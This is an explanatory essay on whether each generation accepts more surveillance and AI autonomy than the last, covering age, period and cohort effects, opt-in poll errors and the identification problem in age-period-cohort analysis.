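# How acceptance of surveillance and automation changes across generations

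## The question and the ideas needed to answer it

Younger and older people often differ in their attitudes to surveillance and automation. Writers on technology tend to predict from this that each generation will tolerate more of both than the last, because people take for granted whatever was already around when they grew up. Surveillance covers cameras, data collection and monitoring by governments, companies and employers. Automation covers software that does work or makes decisions in a person's place. Its newest form raises the question of AI autonomy, the degree to which an AI system decides or acts without a human making or checking the decision.

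Versions of this prediction have been made about both privacy and AI. One anonymous expert quoted in Pew Research Center's *The Future of Privacy*, a collection of forecasts for 2025, expected that privacy "will not be appreciated or understood by upcoming generations". Sam Altman, the chief executive of the AI company OpenAI, made a similar forecast about AI in January 2025, while expecting a first child. Altman said the child would never be smarter than AI, "and that'll be natural" (Fortune, 2025). Singh, writing in Business Standard, also quoted Altman as saying, "I think it's only weird for us".

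Two American polls show why the matter needs more care. In 2023 the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, asked 2,000 Americans whether they would favour government surveillance cameras in every household to reduce domestic violence and other illegal activity. Among adults under 30, 29 percent were in favour, compared with 6 percent of those over 45, which seems to fit the prediction. But *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports that in June 2026, 55 percent of adults under 30 told Pew that the increased use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited, the first time a majority of that age group had said so.

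Cato's analysts admitted that they did not know how much of the camera result was due to respondents' age and how much to their generation. They still warned of a different privacy landscape "if these trends continue", although a single poll cannot show a trend. Reason magazine wrote of the same poll that the idea "seems to be gaining acceptance".

The prediction holds only if five conditions are met. Young people must be more accepting than their elders were at the same age, which is a stronger condition than being more accepting than their elders are now. They must stay that way as they work, raise children and retire. The people born after them must be more accepting still. No scandal or wave of layoffs can lower everyone's acceptance by more than the change between generations has raised it. Finally, acceptance itself must grow, not just use or weariness.

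Someone can believe that a generation keeps its habits and still doubt that the next one will extend them. Michael Nelson, then a visiting professor of internet studies at Georgetown University, took this view in Pew Research Center's *Millennials will make online sharing in networks a lifelong habit*, a 2010 set of expert comments. He compared young people's openness online to the ingrained thrift of those who had lived through the Depression, and expected those young people's children to be "far more closed".

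### Age, cohort and period effects

An age effect is a change in attitude or behaviour that comes with growing older, regardless of when a person was born. Pew Research Center's *The Whys and Hows of Generations Research* (2015) gives voting as an example. Young Americans are less likely to vote than older ones, but become more likely to vote as they age. The Baby Boomers, born between 1946 and 1964, were once disengaged too, and later became some of the most reliable voters.

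A cohort effect is a lasting difference between people born at different times. A birth cohort is the people born in the same span of years, and "generation" is the everyday word for it. In Pew's example, the Great Depression helped to shape a cohort of Americans who supported the Democratic Party for decades afterwards. *Modeling the Evolution of Age and Cohort Effects in Social Research*, a paper from the Minneapolis Fed, defines cohort effects more exactly as an accumulation of interactions between age and period, meaning that events happen to everybody but affect people of some ages more than others, and those effects add up. Columbia University's *Age-Period-Cohort Analysis* attributes roughly this view to epidemiologists and a broader one to sociologists, who treat the cohort effect as the sum of everything a cohort has experienced since birth.

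A period effect affects people of all ages at about the same time. American opinion on legal marijuana is an example. Support among Boomers fell steeply during the 1980s, when the Reagan and Bush administrations took a hard line on drugs. The next generation, then in its early twenties, was also much less favourable than Boomers had been at that age, so Pew Research Center points to the mood of the period rather than to Boomers settling into middle age. Support later recovered, and among Boomers it passed the level of their youth. Columbia's guide also lists changes in how researchers define or collect data as a source of period effects, because they can produce a jump in the results even when nobody has changed their mind.

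People have long disagreed about whether attitudes to online privacy reflect a cohort effect, which lasts as a generation ages, or an age effect, which fades as people get older, though they haven't always used those terms. In the winter of 2009–10, Pew and Elon University asked 895 technology experts and internet users whether young people would stay enthusiastic about sharing personal information as they matured and had families, or would grow out of it. Pew Research Center's *Overview of responses* reports that 67 percent expected the enthusiasm to last and 29 percent expected young people to outgrow it. The respondents had volunteered, so the figures describe only them. Andreas Kluth of The Economist, who was in the minority, argued that the young have always over-shared to make themselves interesting, then discovered the risks and relearned their parents' discretion.

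The forecast depends heavily on which effect causes an age gap. Cato's camera figures can illustrate this for a simplified country with no migration and with adults spread evenly over the ages 18 to 77. Cato found support of 29 percent among adults under 30, 20 percent among those aged 30 to 44, and 6 percent among those 45 and older. Average support in the simplified country would then be 14 percent, which happens to match Cato's figure for all adults.

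Suppose first that the whole gap is an age effect. People drop the idea as they get older, new 18-year-olds take it up, and support stays at 14 percent indefinitely. (It would drift down slightly in an ageing population, since more people would be at the ages that oppose the cameras.)

Now suppose that the whole gap is a cohort effect and that nobody ever changes their mind. Each year one sixtieth of the adults die, with support at 6 percent, and new adults take their place, with support at 29 percent. The yearly change is

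(29 − 6) / 60 ≈ 0.4 percentage points.

Support reaches about 18 percent after a decade and about 27 percent after 33 years, when none of today's older group remain in the population. This is cohort replacement, in which the average changes because the population's membership changes. The rise is slow and depends on future 18-year-olds being at least as favourable as today's, which no current survey can establish.

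The age gap, by contrast, contains no information about period effects. A leak of footage from people's bedrooms, or a notorious murder that a home camera might have prevented, could shift acceptance by ten points in every age group within a year, and the next event could undo that shift. In the imaginary country, cohort replacement would take about 26 years to produce a change that large.

Changes in public opinion usually combine these effects. In the United States, for example, support for same-sex marriage rose partly because more supportive cohorts replaced less supportive ones, and partly because, as Pew notes, every generation became more supportive.

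### Why youth might leave a lasting mark

Cohort replacement can change public opinion only if people keep the views they formed when young. *The Sociological Problem of Generations*, by the sociologist Karl Mannheim (1927), makes the classic argument that they do. It starts by imagining a society in which one generation lives for ever and no other follows it. Such a society would lack what Mannheim called "fresh contact", in which new people encounter an inherited culture and can see it from a new distance. He argued that early impressions settle into a "natural view of the world" which gives later experiences their meaning, and that this view still orients even people who spend their lives rejecting it.

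Young people absorb much of their outlook from older people without anyone noticing, as long as the attitudes involved cause no trouble. Conscious teaching deals with what has become problematic. Mannheim thought that real questioning begins at around 17. This suggests that a child whose household never argued about the camera in the hallway would take it for granted, while a child who grew up during a public fight over cameras might well see them differently.

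Mannheim also observed that successive generations fight different opponents, and that one that shaped older people may not exist for younger people. Cato explains its own poll results in a similar way, saying that Americans over 45 grew up with regular news of the Soviet Union spying on its citizens, while younger Americans did not. This is plausible, but the poll does not test it.

We can't predict from this which way the young will lean. Mannheim rejected the assumption that the younger generation is progressive and the older one conservative, and pointed to German student associations that were less progressive than the old liberals. Fresh contact makes a new attitude possible, but what that attitude is depends on circumstances. Inferring growing tolerance from the arrival of new people alone therefore requires an assumption that Mannheim rejected.

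The demographer Norman Ryder turned the idea into a programme for studying social change. Ryder (1985), in *The Cohort as a Concept in the Study of Social Change*, first published in 1965, describes a society as persisting through "demographic metabolism", the constant replacement of its members. Because individuals have limited flexibility, new members give a society its chance to change; Ryder wrote that a society of immortals would resemble a "stagnant pond". Lutz (2012), in *Demographic Metabolism*, quotes these passages and also notes Ryder's caution that replacement makes change possible but does not guarantee that it is for the better. Ryder's encyclopedia entry *Cohort Analysis*, however, cautions that socialisation continues through life and that nobody should dogmatically ignore adults' capacity to revise their norms.

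Psychologists have stated the claim about individuals more precisely. *Aging and Susceptibility to Attitude Change* (Krosnick and Alwin, 1989) defines the impressionable years hypothesis as the view that people are highly open to attitude change in late adolescence and early adulthood, after which openness drops steeply and stays low for the rest of life. Under the competing increasing persistence hypothesis, people become gradually more resistant to change throughout their lives. The two hypotheses differ most over people in their thirties and forties. If openness has already dropped steeply by then, a new technology will have a lasting effect mainly on the attitudes of those who encounter it young, whereas if openness declines gradually, much of the working-age population can still change its attitudes.

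Lutz adds that some characteristics, such as a person's highest level of education after a certain age, stick by definition, so forecasters can project how a population will be made up on these characteristics decades ahead. For softer characteristics, such as feeling European, researchers have to measure how much they stick. Tolerance of surveillance or of AI autonomy is clearly a soft characteristic.

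### Accepting, using, trusting and giving up

Acceptance means judging a practice permissible. Surveys and commentary often run it together with three other things.

Use is what people do, which can differ from what they think is right. An employee may let software track every keystroke because the job requires it, yet think the tracking is wrong. On the TeachPrivacy blog, the privacy scholar Daniel Solove makes a similar point about the complaint that young people do not care about privacy because they expose so much of their lives. He argues that technology built by older people nudges, manipulates and sometimes forces them to do so. Norms and behaviour may even move in opposite directions. In Pew Research Center's privacy canvass, Joe Kochan, chief operating officer of the broadband venture US Ignite, predicted that people would want more privacy while giving up more control of their data.

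Trust is an expectation about how a system, or whoever runs it, will perform. It can be at odds with acceptance. Someone may oppose face recognition in the street because they trust it to identify them, and someone else may accept an automated parking fine while expecting the machine to make mistakes.

Resignation is giving up on resisting something one still objects to. Pew Research Center (2014) reported, among the themes it drew from its experts, that living a public life had become "the new default" and that few individuals would have the energy or resources to protect themselves. People who are resigned click "agree" and do not complain, just like people who approve. Researchers therefore cannot distinguish the two groups by asking what people do, but they might by asking what ought to be allowed, provided that the question does not present the practice as inevitable.

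This makes the contrast between the two American polls seem less stark. Cato asked whether people favoured a government policy and mentioned a benefit of it in the question, whereas Pew asked how they felt about the spread of a technology. The same 22-year-old could favour the cameras and worry about AI without inconsistency.

### How surveys follow change

A survey taken once, called a cross-section, shows how age groups differ on one date. It cannot show whether the differences come from age or generation, because a person's birth year is just the survey year minus their age. *What Societies Are Polarized About* (2026), a study of political attitudes in 155 countries, reports a gap between young women and young men and states that its data cannot show whether the gap will last or close as people grow older.

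A repeated cross-section puts the same question to a fresh sample each time. Pew Research Center (2026) does much the same when it asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or both equally, rotating the order of the first two answers. The respondents come from a standing pool, the American Trends Panel, but the published figures compare age groups and do not track how particular people changed their answers. Adults under 30 in 2021 and adults under 30 in 2026 are partly different people, because everyone who was 25 or older in 2021 has since left the group. To follow a cohort, an analyst has to compare those aged 18 to 29 in 2021 with those aged 23 to 34 in 2026.

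Generational analysis ideally uses at least 50 years of data, long enough for several generations to pass through the same stages of life, according to Pew Research Center's *Assessing the effects of generation using age-period-cohort analysis*. After reviewing its own practice, Pew later adopted guidelines that limit generational analysis to cases where historical data allow this comparison. Few questions about AI have nearly enough historical data to qualify.

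Even a long repeated cross-section shows only net change. If a tenth of a cohort turns against workplace monitoring while another tenth comes to accept it, the average doesn't change. A panel asks the same people the same question more than once, so it shows these individual changes. *Thoughts on new statistical procedures for age-period-cohort analyses* (2009), which takes party loyalty as its example, suggests that following voters for decades could show how stable their loyalty was and what distinguished those who switched. But people drop out of panels, and answering the same question repeatedly may change how they think about it. A panel also can't by itself separate the effects of ageing from those of the period, because its members grow older at the same rate as the calendar advances.

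### Opinion as an alignment target

An AI system's alignment target is what its behaviour is meant to conform to, which may be a user's instructions, people's stated preferences, a written set of principles, or public opinion as measured by surveys. Suppose a developer used polls to decide how much an AI agent may do before it has to ask a person. If opinion changed only through cohort replacement, the target would go out of date slowly and the developer could revise it every few years. If opinion changed mainly in response to events, a system fitted to one year's answers could be at odds with the public a year later, and the developer could not tell from a second poll which year's answers deserved more weight. If the polls counted resignation as acceptance, the developer would infer permission that the public had not given. Living with autonomous systems may also change what people regard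 as normal (a shifting baseline), in which case the systems would help to set the standard by which people judge them.

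## What an age gap in a single survey can show

In the Cato Institute's (2023) poll on government cameras in every household, 14 percent of respondents supported the idea. Support was 29 percent among adults under 30, 20 percent among those aged 30 to 44, and 6 percent among those over 45. Three-quarters of all respondents were opposed, nearly all of them strongly, and one in ten had no opinion.

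Cato's analysts could not tell whether the age gap was a cohort effect or an effect of youth, but they leaned towards a cohort effect, mainly because of their Cold War argument. The youngest people over 45 were about 11 when the Berlin Wall fell, so they had grown up with news of Soviet spying that younger people missed.

If memory of the Cold War were the main reason, support should jump between people who remember it and people who don't, and should be roughly level among those who don't. Support does differ by 14 points between the over-45s and the 30-to-44s. But it also differs by 9 points between the 30-to-44s and the under-30s, and few people in either group were old enough to follow the news in 1989. With perhaps 500 and 400 respondents in the two groups, a difference that large is unlikely to be chance. Something other than the Cold War must separate the under-30s from people slightly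 older, and it may also separate them from the over-45s.

It's also doubtful that the young lacked examples of government surveillance. Americans in their twenties in 2023 were roughly 10 to 19 when Edward Snowden, a former contractor for American intelligence, exposed the scale of their government's phone and internet surveillance. Soviet informers may have made a deeper impression, but Cato's analysis does not relate support to what respondents remembered or knew about such surveillance.

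Support also varied widely among people who had seen the same news. Cato found 33 percent of African Americans and 25 percent of Hispanic Americans in favour, compared with 11 percent of Asian Americans and 9 percent of white Americans. Younger Americans are more likely to be Black or Hispanic, which probably explains some of the age gap. It can't explain the whole gap, because support among the over-45s was lower than in any of these four groups.

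Cato also suggests that young people are more willing to put safety ahead of freedom, an idea it takes from *The Coddling of the American Mind* by Greg Lukianoff and Jonathan Haidt. That preference would be a cohort effect if they kept it for life, and an age effect if they dropped it once they had households of their own to keep private.

### A telephone survey with a different result

An older survey gives a very different impression of the young. Hoofnagle, King and colleagues (2010), in *How Different are Young Adults from Older Adults*, compared the privacy attitudes of American internet users aged 18 to 24 with those of older users. As they expected, a smaller share of the young expressed concern, but it was still usually a majority. The table gives the percentage who said yes or agreed.

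| Question | 18–24 | 45–54 | 65 and over | All ages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Have you ever refused to give a business information that seemed unnecessary or too personal? | 82 | 93 | 85 | 88 |
| Should people get your permission before uploading a recognisable photo or video of you? | 84 | 90 | 88 | 86 |
| Should the law give people the right to know everything a website knows about them? | 62 | 71 | 69 | 68 |
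| Should the law require websites and advertisers to delete all stored information about a person? | 88 | 94 | 90 | 92 |

The differences are small, and they don't always rise or fall steadily with age. The over-65s were closer to the youngest group than to people around 50 on refusing to give information. People aged 25 to 34 were the least insistent about photos. The differences over the right to know were small enough to be due to chance. Young adults were noticeably more lenient about punishment, with 54 percent wanting to fine a company more than $2,500 for a privacy violation, compared with 69 percent of all respondents.

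Answers also depended on how much detail the question gave. Some 55 percent of the young adults did not want websites to tailor advertisements to their interests. When the interviewer explained that this would mean following them on the site they were visiting, 67 percent said no. That rose to 86 percent for following them on other sites and 90 percent for following them offline, for example in shops. Cato's question, by contrast, mentioned a benefit of the cameras and none of the drawbacks.

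Hoofnagle and colleagues asked respondents five questions about online privacy. Among young adults, 42 percent got all five wrong, and 88 percent got no more than two right. Young adults were also more likely than any other age group to get every question about offline privacy wrong. Many of them believed that the law protected them more than it did. The researchers suggest that this ignorance, rather than a lack of concern, may be an important reason why young people seem careless about what they reveal online. That explanation is an inference from the survey answers. If it is right, young people should grow more guarded as they learn what the law allows, which would be an age effect.

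The survey had only about 140 respondents aged 18 to 24, so a percentage for that group could be off by as much as 8 points, and the survey could easily have missed modest differences between young and old. It also doesn't contradict Cato's poll, which was taken nearly 14 years later and concerned a government rather than companies. The 18-to-24-year-olds of 2009 were 31 to 38 by then, which put them in Cato's middle age group. The telephone survey does rule out a general indifference to privacy among the young, at least in 2009.

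### False answers in online polls

The two surveys also recruited people differently. Hoofnagle and colleagues had interviewers dial random landline and mobile numbers. The response rate was low, at about one in five, but nobody could sign up in the hope of a reward. In an online opt-in poll, people join through banner advertisements or social media, and pollsters often pay them.

Some of these people answer carelessly or falsely to finish quickly. Pew Research Center's *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results* (2024) describes an experiment in which researchers asked opt-in respondents whether they were licensed to operate a nuclear submarine. Almost no Americans are, but 12 percent of the respondents under 30 said yes. So did 24 percent of those who described themselves as Hispanic, compared with 2 percent of everyone else. In another study, Pew asked three opt-in samples and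 three randomly recruited ones 16 yes-or-no questions, on subjects from high blood pressure to workers' compensation. Young and Hispanic opt-in respondents were especially likely to say yes to ten or more, which would be true of hardly anyone. Pew isn't sure why the problem is concentrated in these groups, but it thinks some people may be posing as young or Hispanic to get past screening questions.

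The effect on a headline figure can be large. In December 2023 an opt-in poll by The Economist and YouGov, a polling company, found that 20 percent of adults under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. Undark's *Survey Trolls, Opt-In Polls, and the New Era of Survey Science* (2024) calls the poll "almost certainly wrong". The following month Pew Research Center put the same statement to 5,140 members of its own panel, which it recruits by post from randomly chosen addresses. Three percent of the under-30s agreed, the same as in every other age group. In Pew's survey 23 percent of young adults opposed legal abortion, compared with 48 percent in the opt-in poll. But they were still less likely than older adults to say that Israel has a right to exist.

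Cato's camera poll also came from YouGov. Cato and YouGov collected responses from 2,126 adults between 27 February and 8 March 2023 (Kanapi, 2023, *Overwhelming Majority of Americans Oppose US CBDC*). YouGov builds its samples from an opt-in panel (Good Authority, *A viral poll result got debunked. People are learning the wrong lesson*). For an earlier national survey, it interviewed 2,108 people and then matched them into a sample of 2,000 by gender, age, race and education (Cato Institute, 2020). Judging by the number of responses, it probably did the same in 2023. Matching gives a sample the right mix of stated ages, but it can't detect a false age or an insincere answer.

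Several results look like what false answers would produce. Support for the cameras was rare overall and highest among the under-30s. It was also high among Hispanic respondents, though higher still among African Americans, whom Pew did not single out. The poll was mainly about a digital dollar that the Federal Reserve might issue. Among the 16 percent who supported it, 53 percent also favoured the cameras, compared with 2 percent of those who opposed it. So about 8 percent of the sample favoured both, and made up three-fifths of the cameras' supporters. The Cato Institute suggests that these people were willing to give up privacy for security, but people who clicked "favor" without reading would have produced the same pattern.

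A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Let f be the share of under-30 respondents who answer falsely, y the share of those false respondents who say yes, and s the true support among sincere respondents. Then

measured support = f × y + (1 − f) × s.

If false respondents always say yes, the submarine question implies that f is 12 percent, and true support for the cameras would be about 19 percent rather than 29. The Holocaust question implies that f is about 17.5 percent, and true support would be about 14 percent. If false respondents say yes only half the time, there must be more of them to produce Pew's figures, and true support would be 22 percent based on the submarine question and 17 percent based on the Holocaust question.

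On these assumptions, and if the 6 percent for the over-45s is accurate, the gap between youngest and oldest shrinks from 23 points to between 8 and 16. It would disappear only if about a quarter of the under-30s had answered falsely, all of them in favour. Cato's sample may have contained fewer or more false answers than the ones Pew examined. Still, a smaller but real gap seems more likely than either no gap or the full 23 points. Putting Cato's question to a randomly recruited panel would be a cheap way to settle the matter.

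### Why the gap cannot identify its own cause

Suppose that every respondent had been sincere. The poll would still not show whether acceptance is growing from one generation to the next, and the reason is arithmetical. A person's cohort (year of birth) equals the period (year of the survey) minus the person's age. Let acceptance change in a straight line with each of them:

acceptance = m + a × age + p × period + c × cohort

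Here m is a constant, and a, p and c are slopes: the number of points by which acceptance changes with each additional year of age, each calendar year, and each later year of birth. Now add any number k to a and to c, and subtract it from p. The predicted acceptance changes by

k × age − k × period + k × cohort = k × (age + cohort − period) = 0,

because age plus year of birth always equals the year of the survey. The slopes (a, p, c) and (a + k, p − k, c + k) therefore fit any data equally well, whatever the value of k. Statisticians call this the identification problem, and neither more respondents nor more decades of surveys will remove it. Bell (2020), in *Age Period Cohort Analysis*, points out that nobody can change one of the three while holding the other two constant, short of inventing a time machine or a technology that ages people.

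An invented example makes the consequences easier to see. A pollster repeats a camera question for many decades. In every survey, people are 5 points less favourable for each ten years of age. Each cohort becomes 3 points less favourable per decade as it gets older. People of any given age are 2 points more favourable than people of that age were a decade before. At least three explanations fit all of this perfectly (slopes in points per decade):

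| Explanation | Age slope | Period slope | Cohort slope | Change in average acceptance per decade if the period trend stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cohort effect | −5 | +2 | 0 | 0 |
| No period effect | −3 | 0 | +2 | +2 |
| No age effect | 0 | −3 | +5 | +5 |

If there is no cohort effect, people become less accepting of the cameras as they age, while events make everyone more accepting. If there is no age effect, each generation is far more accepting than the last, while events steadily reduce everyone's acceptance. The explanations imply the same results for every past survey. If all the trends continue and the population's age structure stays the same, they also give the same forecast, that average acceptance will rise by 2 points a decade. Fosse and Winship (2019), in *Analyzing Age-Period-Cohort Data*, note that straight-line forecasts avoid the identification problem for this reason.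 But the forecasts differ if circumstances change, as the last column shows, so predicting what happens then requires knowing which explanation is true.

A single survey contains even less information, because it measures only the age slope minus the cohort slope. If Cato's over-45s were on average 37 years older than its under-30s, the published gap of 23 points comes to about −6 points per decade of age. An age slope of −6 with no cohort effect would produce this, as would a cohort slope of +6 with no age effect, or an age slope of −8 with a cohort slope of −2. In the last case, if there was no period effect, each generation would be less accepting of cameras than the previous one was at the same age, even though young people would be more accepting than older people at the time of the poll.

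A small age gap is no more conclusive. Fosse (2023), in *Dissecting the Lexis Table*, constructs an artificial dataset in which the outcome rises by 0.08 a year within each cohort and by 0.10 a year among people of any given age. Yet in any one survey, the outcome differs by only 0.02 for each year of age. Similarly, the near-agreement between young and old that Hoofnagle and colleagues found in 2009 is compatible with rapid change in either direction, provided that both groups' views were moving together.

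### What many surveys can establish

Adding k tilts the three straight lines but can't bend them, so researchers with many years of data can measure bends and jumps without solving the identification problem. Examples would be a sudden drop in acceptance in every age group after a scandal, or one cohort that differs from those born just before and after it. Bell describes a study of mortality in several countries in which the two world wars appeared as period effects and the 1919 influenza pandemic as a cohort effect. Gentle curves are harder to interpret. A hump around a flat line means that acceptance rose and then fell, but around a steep line it may only mean that acceptance rose more slowly later on.

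The prediction that each generation will accept more surveillance than the last describes a steady trend between cohorts, and the data do not show whether that trend exists.

Some sums of the slopes can be measured because k cancels out. The age slope plus the period slope is the rate at which a cohort's acceptance changes as it grows older. The cohort slope plus the period slope is the rate at which acceptance at a given age changes over time. These sums can refute some theories. In the invented example, the slopes can't all be positive, because each cohort's acceptance falls over time, and they can't all be negative, because acceptance at any given age rises.

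### Ways of going further, and what they assume

To get separate slopes for age, period and cohort, a researcher has to add an assumption that doesn't come from the data. Most leave out one of the three, often without mentioning the problem. This assumes that the missing variable has neither a slope nor any bends. The assumption about bends is testable, as Fosse and Winship observe, but researchers rarely test it. The way a graph is drawn can also introduce such an assumption. Bell plots one set of invented health data twice, and health seems to improve with age when he joins the points by survey year but to decline when he joins them by cohort.

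Other researchers impose a constraint that looks harmless, for example that 18- and 19-year-olds have the same age effect. This fixes k, which makes the calculation possible. But if the true effects differ by a tenth of a point, the constraint shifts the age slope by a tenth of a point for *every* year of life. That is an error of 5 points over 50 years, with matching errors in the period and cohort slopes. A different constraint gives different slopes and fits the data just as well, so the error can't be detected from the fit. Constraints can be reasonable when a theory supports them. Bell gives the example of a tuberculosis study whose researchers had grounds for treating ages 5 to 9 and 10 to 14 alike. It's hard to think of a comparable theory about attitudes to cameras.

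Some methods choose the constraint automatically. The intrinsic estimator, which several prominent studies have used, picks the combination of effects that is closest to zero. Nothing about public opinion suggests that this combination is the true one, and Fosse and Winship show that the estimates change with technical choices such as the number of survey years in the data.

Hierarchical models are more popular. They treat age as a continuous influence on each person, and survey years and cohorts as groups that each shift the result up or down. Pew Research Center demonstrated the method on nearly 60 years of American census surveys. It estimated that, of the people aged 23 to 38 in four selected years, 38 percent would have been married if they had all been Millennials, and 68 percent if they had all belonged to the Silent Generation or an earlier one. Pew found no clear difference between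 generations in moving house, although Millennials had seemed different there too.

The model assumes that the groups' shifts are random draws scattered around zero. The fitting procedure therefore penalises large shifts, and a steady trend across cohorts requires large shifts at both ends. Fosse and Winship report that in the usual version, which has more cohorts than survey years, the estimated cohort trend is nearly always close to zero. They find it flat for political independence, trust in other people and vocabulary. A researcher who used this version to study attitudes to surveillance would probably conclude that generations don't matter, whether or not they do.

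Pew's version had only five generations and dozens of survey years, so the same bias may not apply, and Pew did find a strong generational difference in marriage. But the results also depend on how researchers group years and cohorts. Pew warned that the method rests on assumptions that may not hold, and that the model treats each generation separately instead of estimating a smooth trend.

Another approach is to measure the causes. Cato's Cold War argument is about one such cause, and researchers could measure it by asking people how much they heard about Soviet surveillance when they were growing up. If researchers measured every pathway through which any one of age, period or cohort affects acceptance, they could recover all three slopes. Measuring every pathway is difficult, but they can partly check whether they have done so by testing whether any bends remain unexplained.

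Fosse and Winship prefer to estimate a range. They state explicitly what they assume about the direction or shape of an effect, then work out which slopes remain possible. In the invented example, if growing older never makes people more accepting of cameras, the cohort slope can be at most +5 points per decade. If period effects have not lowered acceptance either, it can be at most +2. When several assumptions together leave no possible slopes, at least one of them must be false. In an analysis of American homicide, Fosse and Winship assumed that the effect of age rises during adolescence and falls after young adulthood, and that the period effect did not fall during the crack epidemic of the late 1980s. These assumptions narrowed the possible slopes to a very small range.

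Criminologists know a lot about how violence varies with age, but nobody knows as much about how acceptance of surveillance does. The experts Pew canvassed in 2009–10 disagreed about, among other things, whether people become more guarded as they mature. Bounds on the cohort trend will therefore often be wide, but a wide range is more useful than a precise number produced by an arbitrary constraint.

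The demographer Norman Ryder thought researchers should stop trying to separate the three effects, which he called "a question without an answer" (quoted in Fosse and Winship, 2023, *The Anatomy of Cohort Analysis*). He wanted them to follow each cohort's "career", or its path as it ages, and compare it with the careers of other cohorts. Fosse and Winship did this for the strength of Americans' attachment to political parties and found that it grew within cohorts as they aged but fell steeply from each cohort to the next. Such a description needs no outside assumption about the slopes, but it can't show why anything changed, because both trends include the effects of whatever was happening in the country at the time. Bell reports the objection that such summaries are often meaningless if the underlying effects are unknown.

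The objection has less force when the question is whether tolerance is growing. Comparing today's 25-year-olds with the 25-year-olds of 2005, and then following both groups into middle age, would show whether the young are more accepting than their elders were at that age, and whether they stay that way. For this, someone must have asked the same question, or recorded the same behaviour, year after year. The economists Avi Goldfarb and Catherine Tucker had such records of people's refusals to disclose their income in online surveys.

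## Repeated measurements of privacy and surveillance attitudes

Goldfarb and Tucker (2012), in *Shifts in Privacy Concerns*, measured privacy concern by whether people declined to state their income in online surveys. They used more than three million responses, collected from 2001 to 2008 by a market research company that tested how well online advertisements worked. Visitors leaving a web page saw a pop-up window inviting them to answer questions about a product and then give their age, sex, zip code and income.

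Refusing to answer the income question is a behavior, so measuring it avoids the problem that people may overstate how much they care about privacy. The company also kept the question the same throughout. Respondents gained nothing obvious by answering it and risked little, so a change in refusals probably wasn't a response to changing rewards. Respondents weren't simply tired of the questionnaire either, since fewer than 0.5 percent refused any of the other questions.

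On average, 13 percent of respondents refused to state their income. The refusal rate rose by 1.3 percentage points a year. It was also 0.23 points higher for each additional year of age, so a 45-year-old was 4.6 points more likely to refuse than a 25-year-old. These estimates adjust for sex, county, month, and the kinds of website and product involved.

The gap between young and old also widened. When Goldfarb and Tucker allowed the yearly rise to differ by age, they estimated it at about 0.8 points for 25-year-olds and 1.9 points for 65-year-olds, so the gap between these ages grew by about a point a year.

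Young people also became more guarded between 2001 and 2008. On these estimates, 25-year-olds in 2008 were about 6 points more likely to refuse than 25-year-olds in 2001. Because this comparison holds age constant, it stands whatever mix of period and cohort effects caused the difference. A survey of these people in any single year would have shown that the young were more open than the old, and a reader might have predicted that openness would spread as the young replaced the old. That prediction requires young people to be more accepting than their elders were at the same age, and on this measure they were less so.

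### Three explanations of the same rise

Goldfarb and Tucker's equation has a term for age and a term for the year of the survey, but none for year of birth. In effect it sets the cohort slope to zero:

refusal rate = constant + 0.0023 × age + 0.0130 × period + 0 × cohort

Because of the identification problem, other slopes fit the data equally well. Subtracting 0.0023 from the age and cohort slopes and adding it to the period slope removes the age effect. Adding 0.0130 to the age and cohort slopes and subtracting it from the period slope removes the period effect. The last column of the table shows how the average refusal rate would change if only the period trend stopped.

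| Explanation | Age slope | Period slope | Cohort slope | Change in refusals per decade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cohort effect | 0.0023 | 0.0130 | 0 | none |
| No age effect | 0 | 0.0153 | −0.0023 | down 2.3 points |
| No period effect | 0.0153 | 0 | 0.0130 | up 13 points |

A 45-year-old is 4.6 points more likely to refuse than a 25-year-old who answered in the same year, whether we assume no age effect or no period effect. If there is no age effect, the gap comes from being born 20 years earlier, at 0.23 points per year. If there is no period effect, being 20 years older adds 30.6 points and being born 20 years earlier subtracts 26.

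The explanations imply opposite effects of cohort replacement. If age has no effect, later-born people are less private, and something that happened between 2001 and 2008 made everyone more guarded. Once its influence stopped growing, refusals would fall slowly as older people died. If there is no period effect, later-born people are more private and everyone becomes much more guarded with age, so cohort replacement would raise refusals steeply.

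The data alone are not enough to choose between these explanations, but outside judgement helps. An age slope of 0.0153 means that a person's chance of refusing rises by 61 percentage points between the ages of 25 and 65. It is hard to believe that ageing always has so large an effect, so at least part of the rise was probably a period effect.

A weaker assumption, that people don't become more open about their income as they age, limits the cohort effect in the other direction. The cohort slope then can't be lower than −0.0023, so cohort replacement reduced refusals by at most 0.23 points a year. Refusals still rose by 1.3 points a year, so even in the case most favourable to the idea that young people are increasingly open, the period effect over those eight years must have been more than six times as strong as the effect of cohort replacement.

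### More things came to feel private

Goldfarb and Tucker attribute part of the rise to a change in which situations people regarded as private. Each respondent answered questions about a product before the income question, and earlier experiments had shown that the first questions in a survey can make people more guarded. Goldfarb and Tucker therefore divided the products into personal ones (such as loans, insurance, birth control and cancer drugs) and non-personal ones (such as films and household goods).

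At the start of the period, people were 2.4 points less likely to refuse after questions about a non-personal product than after questions about a personal one. That gap shrank by 0.32 points a year, a rate that would close it in about eight years. By 2008, people were nearly as likely to refuse after questions about detergent as after questions about a mortgage. Refusals rose by 1.0 point a year in the surveys on personal products and by 1.32 points a year in the rest. Goldfarb and Tucker attribute the extra 0.32 points, or 24 percent of the 1.32-point rise, to the spread of privacy concerns into new contexts.

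The explanation is plausible, but it leaves most of the rise unexplained. Goldfarb and Tucker expected less change in the surveys on personal products, because people had always known to be discreet about money and health. Refusals in those surveys did rise more slowly, but still by a point a year.

Internet experience doesn't seem to explain the remainder. *Technology, Age, and Shifting Privacy Concerns* (Goldfarb and Tucker, 2011), an earlier and longer version of the work, found that people who spent 31 hours a week or more online were 1.7 points less likely to refuse than those who spent less than an hour. Time online was also growing fastest among older people, which should have narrowed the age gap rather than widened it. Heavy users were more open than light users in any given year, yet the public as a whole became more guarded as use spread. Differences between a society's heavy and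 light users are therefore not a reliable basis for predicting how exposure will affect the society as a whole.

Goldfarb and Tucker also use the change in contexts to explain why the age gap widened. Older people had always been especially guarded after personal questions, so their refusals increased more than young people's as more topics came to seem personal. The evidence for this explanation is weaker. When the researchers used a broader definition of personal products, covering whole categories such as health and financial services, refusals still rose faster after non-personal questions, but the steeper extra rise among older people was no longer statistically significant.

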